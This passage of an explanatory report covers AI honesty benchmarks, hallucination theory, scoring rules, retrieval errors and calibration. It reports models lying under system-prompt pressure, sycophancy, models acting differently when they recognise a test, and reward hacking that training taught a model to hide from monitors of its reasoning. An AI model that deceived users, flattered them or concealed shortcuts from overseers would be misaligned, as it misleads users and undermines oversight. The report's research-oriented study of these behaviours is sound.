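The fourth row is odd but consistent with the definition, since someone who says what they disbelieve can be right by accident. Ren and colleagues choose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, instead of checking separately whether a model intends to deceive. They also count only explicit falsehoods, so a misleading but true answer like Saint Athanasius's "Not far away" would pass the test.

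*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In some cases, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot, contains facts that the chatbot is supposed to misrepresent to users. In other cases, the model is asked to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains false claims, or write disinformation.

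The first results, from March 2025, are now out of date, but they show clearly that a model can be accurate without being honest. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Many of the models that lied gave the right answer when Ren and colleagues asked neutrally.

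Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model with no consistent belief can't lose points. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. Evasion also raises a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, although no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. If we count only cases in which it stated its belief or lied, its score is at most 63%.

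The automated grading is imperfect too. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the results agreed with the automated process 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier statements had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This suggests that the test usually detects statements the model itself can identify as false, though disagreement in about one case in six is sizeable.

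Scores had risen a good deal by 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached an honesty rate of 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of a report by Anthropic. The company tests its models on the public part of the benchmark. Ren and colleagues kept 500 cases private to detect models that had adapted to the published ones. A high score on the private cases would be more convincing.

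Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower MASK honesty rate for this model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model more often followed system prompts that called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It identified the claims as false in its written reasoning but went along with them, partly because it judged them to be "low-harm".

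Its factual knowledge had not declined in the same way. On a test of factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, just below the earlier Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero, so it too can be the same for models that behave differently. A model that gets 70% right and 13% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 60% right and 3% wrong and abstains on the rest. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

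In simulated conversations and tasks, however, Anthropic found the model somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a job. The MASK result seems to reflect obedience more than a general readiness to deceive. That obedience still matters to users, because the business that writes the system prompt may want to mislead them. But someone who asks for a moon-landing hoax story and gets one has not been deceived, so it also matters who reads the false statement and what they have been told about it.

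Testing one answer per case can understate the risk that a model will lie to a user who asks repeatedly. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version of the test in a UK government software library, lets testers repeat each case and count it as a lie if any attempt contains one. If a model lied at random in 5% of attempts, testers who tried each case ten times would record lies in about 40% of cases. Real lies probably cluster in certain cases, so the true figure would be lower.

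Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's simulated conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. These were not MASK cases, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A high honesty score is less reassuring if the model might be honest because it thinks it is being tested.

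### Honesty as admitting ignorance

Two groups of researchers published measures in 2026 that use "honesty" to mean something else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measures "epistemic honesty", or whether a model admits the limits of its knowledge. The researchers wrote 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer. A quarter are about invented people, places and works, and another quarter are about events after the model's training. The rest are about very obscure facts or a value that the researchers blacked out of a document.

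They combine three scores. Restraint is the share of questions on which the model abstains or qualifies its answer. Avoidance of falsehood is the share on which it gives no unqualified wrong answer. The calibration score covers only its unqualified answers. The formula is:

Epistemic honesty = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehood + 0.25 × calibration

Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest epistemic honesty score of the 14 models, at 0.81, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest, at 0.31. Inability to read the documents does not explain the spread, because the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly when Şenol and colleagues restored the blacked-out values. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 of these questions correctly but scored only 0.41 for epistemic honesty.

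The combined score hides large differences in behaviour. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed restraint on 86% of questions and scored 0.58 for calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini showed restraint on 28% and scored 0.63 for calibration. A model could also get a combined score of almost 1 by declining 2,999 questions and answering one correctly with complete confidence. Rewarding refusals is reasonable when the questions were chosen to be unanswerable, but the score doesn't measure whether a model also declines questions it could answer.

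The automatic classifier that sorted the responses is a further weakness. Two people who independently sorted a sample agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the classifier agreed with the final human labels at a kappa of only 0.41. It understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, but by less for Claude models than for others. The same four Claude models still led under the human labels, so the broad ranking is more believable than the exact scores.

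*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models in Dutch for Amsterdam's city government. The city's advisers had said they could accept a model failing to answer if it was open about its limits. The paper therefore defines honesty as the share of 530 prompts on which a model appropriately acknowledges a limitation. Some prompts rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Others need up-to-date facts, specialist expertise, or something other than text, such as a picture.

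GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers, but they did not test this. Like Şenol and colleagues, they turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

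None of this tests whether a model says what it believes. Suppose a chatbot invents a founding year for an institute that doesn't exist and gives the same year however the question is worded. Under MASK's rules, it is honest because it has a consistent belief and states it. If it gives a different year each time, the same rules treat it as having no belief, so it can't be lying. Şenol and colleagues would count an unqualified falsehood in both cases, and Samson and colleagues would count a failure to spot a false premise.

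MASK comes closest to measuring honesty in the strict sense, while the two 2026 measures are closer to measuring care for accuracy, in Williams's sense. A city choosing a chatbot for its residents may reasonably care more about accuracy than about lies. But a low score on either 2026 measure doesn't show that a model says things it believes to be false.

### What counts as a machine's belief

Ren and colleagues treat a belief as a consistent pattern of answers. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also give directions to Paris when someone wants to travel to the French capital. This definition avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds, and it lets outsiders test models whose internal workings are secret.

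Consistent answers to a question asked three times are weak evidence, though, since a model repeating a stock phrase would pass. The indirect questions are more informative, but there are only two, and they exist only for yes-or-no propositions. The definition also doesn't rule out strategic delusion, in which training has taught a model to give a convenient falsehood even in reply to neutral questions. The falsehood then counts as the model's belief, and the model counts as honest.

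Researchers can look for beliefs inside a model. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones. A simple method is to subtract the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones. With only two numbers per sentence, if true sentences average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). A new sentence at (2.8, 4) is closer to the true average along that direction, so the method labels it true. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for both groups.

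A useful direction has to work on sentences unlike those that researchers used to find it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. The classifiers labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that carried over between quite different sets of simple statements. Changing a model's activations along such a direction made it treat some false statements as true, which is evidence that the model uses the direction and doesn't merely contain it. Bao and colleagues found that training classifiers on simple statements also helped to identify correct answers to questions. Their classifiers handled negated sentences in a large model but not in a small one.

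Critics doubt that these classifiers detect truth, or what the model represents as true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's and found that they failed on simple negations. One explanation is that a classifier can learn to detect familiar pairings of words, such as "Paris" and "France", which appear together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In affirmative sentences, familiarity and truth usually go together, so the fault doesn't show until someone tests the classifier on negated ones.

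Another method is designed to work without labelled examples. It searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 100%, as consistent beliefs should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2023 that many other properties satisfy this condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each text, the method found a direction that identified the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could find a direction that identified her opinion. Processing and producing text about many people's opinions requires keeping track of them, so a model may well have a direction for what a particular speaker believes.

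Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. It should be mostly accurate, be coherent (so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true), work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model when producing answers. The early classifiers failed on coherence. Larger models do better on coherence and across subjects, and Marks and Tegmark's experiment supports the condition about use. The evidence is growing, but it comes mostly from short, uncontroversial statements, where truth, common opinion and expert opinion nearly always coincide.

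Even a direction in a model's activations that reliably separates true statements from false ones would not by itself detect lies, because a model writing a novel produces false sentences without deceiving anyone. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore trained classifiers to detect deception directly, using contrasts between honest and deceptive behaviour in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The classifiers also worked in more realistic cases, such as hiding insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

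The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence. If one response in a thousand is deceptive and the classifier catches 97% of those, a million responses will produce about 970 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct, so someone would have to investigate each one before concluding that the response was deceptive.

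## Why trained language models state falsehoods

Many of a language model's false statements involve no deception, so even a perfect deception detector would miss them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

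Some researchers attribute language models' false statements to the statistics of learning from text and to tests that reward guessing. Another cause is that training rewards whatever a grader accepts as true, and graders make mistakes.

### Learning from text

The first stage of training fits a model to a huge body of text, producing a base model. Some of the base model's errors come from false statements in that text, such as popular misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would state falsehoods even if all of the text were true.

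Their proof links writing true statements to the apparently easier task of telling true statements from false ones. It runs as follows:

1. Divide all the plausible statements on a subject into V valid ones and E errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set a true-or-false test. Half the questions are statements drawn from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.
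3. Use the model to take the test. It assigns a probability to every statement, so mark a statement "valid" if its probability is above 1/E and "error" if it is not.
4. Look at the errors that the model marks as valid. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces these falsehoods at least twice as often as they cause mistakes in the test.
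5. Look at the valid statements that the model marks as errors. If they make up 30% of the training text, they cause mistakes on 15% of the test. A model that matches the text well will also produce low-probability statements about 30% of the time. At most V/E of its output can be low-probability statements that are valid, since there are only V valid statements and each of these has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of that 30% is false.

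Adding the two cases gives the result:

Rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of test mistakes − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how well the model matches the training text. It is the difference between the share of that text that the model marks as valid and the share of its own output that it marks as valid.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about one woman's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model marks them all as errors. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, a mistake rate of 50%. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives a false-statement rate of at least 100% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Random guessing among 365 dates would produce about the same rate.

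Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its training score, and ordinary training tends to make such easy improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but they matched less closely after further training.

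The argument applies to any method of matching the distribution of a body of text, not only to models that write one word at a time. A model can be an exception if it departs from that distribution, for example by writing "I don't know" far more often than people do in print.

Some errors arise because a model can't represent a pattern in the text. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so such a model gives them the same continuation probabilities. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

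Better models remove errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process chunks such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. But reasoning does not help with facts that a model has no way to work out, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Birthdays that appear once

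For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training statements.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Famous people's birthdays appear thousands of times, but 20 million people have a single mention each, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%. For N statements and 364 wrong dates, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

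Rate of false birthdays ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million statements, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. If δ is zero, at least 18% of the model's responses will be false birthdays. The paper describes a learning method that would keep the rate to about 20.1% or less in this case, so nobody could raise the lower bound much. But with only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 90% and the bound is uninformative.

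Facts seen only once help predict errors because they indicate how many facts the training data lack. Suppose we hide one of the 100 million statements at random. There is a 20% chance that it was the only mention of that person's birthday, so the remaining data don't contain it. Similarly, when someone asks for another birthday from the same population, there is roughly a 20% chance that the training data don't contain it. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

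The errors need not be about people mentioned only once in the data. The learning method in the paper memorises every birthday in its data, including theirs, and guesses only about people who do not appear there. It guesses because texts that mention a person's birthday usually give the date, and a model that matches those texts will do the same.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each fact is random and independent of the others.
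- Each question has one correct answer, and there is only one way to write it.
- The training data contain no errors.
- Users ask about the same mix of people as the training data cover.
- The model matches the text, so that δ is small.

Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the data contain errors or when people can state a fact in several ways. They also expect more errors when the questions differ from the training data, although users who mostly ask about famous people would surely see fewer. The first assumption is the most restrictive, because many facts are partly predictable. A model whose training data never mention a particular Icelandic politician can still make a good guess at her native language. The last assumption holds best for base models, and developers can deliberately make it false in later training.

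### Right-or-wrong marking

Developers train a base model further before they release it, often partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that many hallucinations persist because of the benchmarks on which developers compete. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than an abstention. Someone who guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and lose no points for the other 997.

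Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its guidelines suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a system still gains by guessing when its search fails.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model is right with probability c, the expected score from answering is:

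c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) The table shows the expected score from answering under four rules.

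| Confidence | Right-or-wrong marking | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 80 right, while a more cautious model answers 70 and gets 66 right. Under right-or-wrong marking, the first model scores 80 and the cautious one 66. With t at 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the first model scores 20 and the cautious one 54.

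Some school exams have long had similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to tell the model the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to choose between a cautious model and a bold one, whereas a single model could do best at every stated threshold. The second is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised hallucination tests, which they think developers would neglect in favour of the better-known scores.

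Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give false answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The second, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. An accuracy ranking would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

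Under the proposed rule with t at 0.75, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini −201, while a program that always abstained would have scored zero. Scoring the models this way is a little unfair, since nobody had told them about a penalty. Comparing the two models also can't show that right-or-wrong marking made o4-mini guess, because they differ in many other ways. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They can cause them indirectly if developers use the scores to train models or to decide which ones to release.

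Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 short questions. With the threshold t at 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average, and all 12 scored worse than if they had always abstained. On a subset of the questions, Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", which raised abstention to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. Without it, raising t slightly reduced abstention, though under the rule it should have increased it.

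These models hardly used the threshold even when they were given the probability that an answer was correct. Moon tested this because the models might have been unable to judge their own chances of being right. Each model received a candidate answer with its probability and chose whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged about 0.04.

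Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, a 2026 version of the Kalai paper tested four frontier models, and all abstained more as the threshold t rose. But when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored below a program that always abstained. A better scoring rule can reveal overconfidence and give developers a reason to reduce it, but they still have to train models to respond to the rule.

### When the grader is wrong

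Penalising false answers only helps if the grader can recognise them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a basic difficulty in getting a system to reveal its latent knowledge, which is information that it represents internally but may not report.

The report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have predicted this, and so may represent internally that the diamond is gone. The owner wants to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about it. People label examples with the right answers, and training rewards the reporter for giving those answers.

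Training could produce a reporter that translates the information inside the system, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. When the picture is in place, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the imitator reports that it is safe. But on every example that people have judged correctly, both give the same answer and earn the same reward.

Graders' mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose they label 1,000 examples and a trick fools them in 20. The translator matches 980 labels and the imitator matches all 1,000, so training favours the imitator, which tells people what they already believe. Collecting more labels would not help if the graders were fooled just as often.

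Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered remedies such as rewarding simpler reporters, and described a way each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so a remedy's failure by that standard doesn't mean that training will usually produce an imitator. Translating what the model knows might be easier to learn than a detailed model of human mistakes. However, both kinds of reporter could score well on questions that people can answer, so an owner can't tell from good scores which one training has produced. Researchers who look for a truth direction inside a model face the same difficulty.

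Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them at the expense of the truth. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five chatbots, which often praised a piece of writing more when users said they liked it and abandoned correct answers when users questioned those answers. Sycophancy may explain the quick retractions that Pritchard treated as a sign of indifference to the truth.

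Sharma and colleagues also examined the human ratings that developers use to train models. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Software trained to predict the ratings sometimes did the same. A model trained to earn such ratings would learn some flattery even if the ratings usually favored the truth.

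In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had been limiting flattery. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect under more controlled conditions, in a simulated shop.

Users may also resist the caution that Kalai and colleagues want to reward. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. Even if every benchmark rewarded caution, models that say "I don't know" could therefore still receive lower user ratings.

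A grader can also reward concealment. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A model may mention the shortcut in its written reasoning, and if developers penalise such passages, the model can earn more reward by hiding the shortcut.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning. The report says that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

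If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number that the model's reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that they declined in the first run because of the pressure on the reasoning. But this was one small run that Google analysed afterwards, and it was not part of any released model.

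An answer key can be wrong even when nobody is trying to please or fool the grader. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but consulting the physicists who had set those problems revealed subtle mistakes in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected the mistakes, the model's answers to all of these problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

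If developers had used the original key for training, they would have rewarded the model for reproducing the experts' mistakes. In this case, people rechecked the key because the model disagreed with it. They would have had no such reason to recheck an answer if the model had made the same error as the expert, so checking only the disagreements tends to leave shared errors in the key. Such errors should become harder to find as models improve, since fewer people will be able to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

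### Whether falsehoods are inevitable

Some researchers argue that language models will always hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli prove that for every computable language model there is a computable set of correct answers that the model will sometimes fail to match. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. It numbers the models in a list and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The list can also consist of a single model at each stage of its training, so more training doesn't prevent such errors. In a stronger version, a model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

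*Hallucination is Inevitable* concludes that a language model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by methods such as writing out its reasoning before it answers. The proof supports this, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli defined the "correct answers" to contradict the models. The correct answer to an ordinary factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, does not depend on a model's output.

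Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. A system that must answer yes or no to every question of this kind will get some of them wrong. This limit applies to every computable system, including calculators and databases, so it doesn't explain why language models make up people's birthdays.

These theorems also do not give an error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors can be unavoidable but very rare. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot fails on every question longer than a million pages. There are infinitely many such questions, but no user will ever ask one.

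The other reply is that a system may abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a program that never hallucinates: it can use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and output "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models that meet the conditions of their theorem. A program that always abstains also avoids every falsehood, so the useful measure is how many correct answers a system can give without making any mistakes.

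Imamura shows that a mathematical limit on this number remains even with abstention. Take a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Some of its statements are provable, some are refutable, and others are neither. We might want a program that answers "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every refutable one, and anything, including "I don't know", to the rest.

No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. Its "yes" answers would form a computable set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and logicians have proved that no such set exists. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

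A program could correctly answer every question whose answer can be proved or refuted, if it were allowed to run forever on the others. It would search through all possible proofs and stop when it found one that settled the question. But someone who had waited a year would not know whether an answer was still coming.

The limit doesn't apply to simpler subjects such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every statement. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and is not an estimate of how often real chatbots hallucinate. The theorem gives no reason to think that questions about birthdays or opening hours are too hard for a system that can look up the answers or decline to give one.

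Kalai and colleagues also mention a related trade-off. Other researchers have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text.

Language models can abstain, so it is not true that every language model must state falsehoods. But knowing when to abstain is harder for a language model than for the program with the database, which can check whether a question is on its list. The model has to estimate whether its answer is right. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answer, since a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori. The estimate is harder to make when a model has learned something about the subject, as the four frontier models presumably had when they scored below a program that always abstained.

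Even a well-calibrated model will state some falsehoods unless it answers only when it is certain. A developer who wanted to eliminate them would have to restrict the system to what it can calculate or look up in a database, and someone would still have to keep the database correct.

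## What design methods add, and what each one guarantees

Few developers restrict a system that tightly, because people want to ask about more than any one database holds. Developers usually keep the language model and add a search engine, a calculator, a checking step or another round of training. These additions reduce false answers, but none guarantees that an answer is true.

### Retrieving documents and citing them

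A system with retrieval first turns the user's question into a search, fetches a few documents, and puts passages from them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to its sources. Retrieval helps most with facts the model can't have learned well, such as last week's election result or a birthday that appears only once in its training data.

If the cited source supports the claim, the answer agrees with the source. The answer may still be false, because the source may be wrong.

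Many citations don't support the claims they are attached to. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each system divides the work among language models, called agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

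Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 requests and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each request. They used an automatic judge to compare every sentence with the material that the agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if it lacked citations it needed. The judge's labels matched people's on 38 of 50 sentences.

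In a system called MS-Agent, agents summarised one document at a time, and fewer than 1% of the sampled sentences in their summaries contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one component summarised all the results of a search together, and 62% of its sampled sentences contained a mistake. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were faults in the citations. A claim with a faulty citation might well be true, but a reader could not properly check it. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose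 by about five percentage points.

A system can also cite its sources faithfully but choose the wrong ones. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures these separately in a small system. Showing the model more of each document raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%. But the search stage limited the system to citing about 40% of the documents it should have cited, so a score combining both measures stayed near 0.22.

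Even when a tool has the right document, a small change of wording can make its answer false. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to errors from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes an answer from Perplexity that Vladimir Putin had been Russia's president for 25 years. One source had said that he ruled for 25 years, including four as prime minister.

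Citations let users find such errors, but Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

### Calculators, databases and proof checkers

A language model can pass part of a question to a program better suited to answering it. The model writes a request in an agreed format, other software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If the program works properly, the result is correct for the request the model wrote.

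But the model can write the wrong request. Suppose a customer asks how much of a £90 bill is VAT, a 20% sales tax that the price already includes. The model sends 90 × 0.2 to the calculator, which correctly returns 18. The tax is £15, because £75 plus 20% is £90.

In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues tested how much it helps a language model to have a computer do its arithmetic. They gave school maths problems to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It got about 66% right when it wrote out its reasoning in words, and 72% when it wrote a short program for a computer to run. When they replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell below 25% with reasoning in words but only to about 61% with programs. Since the computer did the arithmetic in the programs, most of the remaining mistakes were probably in how the model had set up the problems.

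Databases have the same limit. Suppose a shop owner asks how many customers ordered something in March, and the model writes a query that counts orders. If 900 customers placed 1,200 orders, the database correctly counts 1,200 orders, but the answer to the owner's question is 900. The count will also reflect any mistakes a clerk made when entering the orders.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee, but it covers only the formal statement. With all three tools, the remaining risk is mostly in the translation from ordinary language. This is an improvement because the translation is often short enough to read. Someone who sees "90 × 0.2" has a fair chance of spotting the mistake, whereas nobody can inspect the billions of calculations behind a model's unaided answer.

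### Training to abstain and to state confidence

Developers can train a model on examples that answer some questions with "I don't know", but it is hard to decide which questions those should be. They can't simply have the model abstain whenever it gives its answer a low probability, because the probability of an answer is spread among the many ways to word it.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, used Pythia, a model whose training data are public, to find out what the model could have learned. They searched the data for documents that answered each of thousands of trivia questions, and counted a question as answerable if they found one. An earlier method had counted a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions the earlier method counted as unanswerable were answerable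 from the training data.

They conclude that the earlier method wrongly treats inconsistency as ignorance. The distinction matters to a developer, who might help the model recall facts from its training data instead of teaching it to abstain. It matters less to a user, because a model that gets a fact right one time in three should usually abstain, whether or not the fact was in its training data.

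Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One method applies a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. For claims that are true 80% of the time, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, while stating either 60% or 100% gives 0.20.

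At best, this training gives users confidence figures that match how often the model's answers are true across a class of questions like those it was trained on. It doesn't show which answers are false. The tool that was right on 98% of common questions and 58% of rare ones would be perfectly calibrated overall if it reported its average accuracy, 94%, as its confidence in every answer, but its users would get no warning about the rare questions. The model also learns to be confident in any misconception that the people marking its claims share.

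### Training a model to report its own faults

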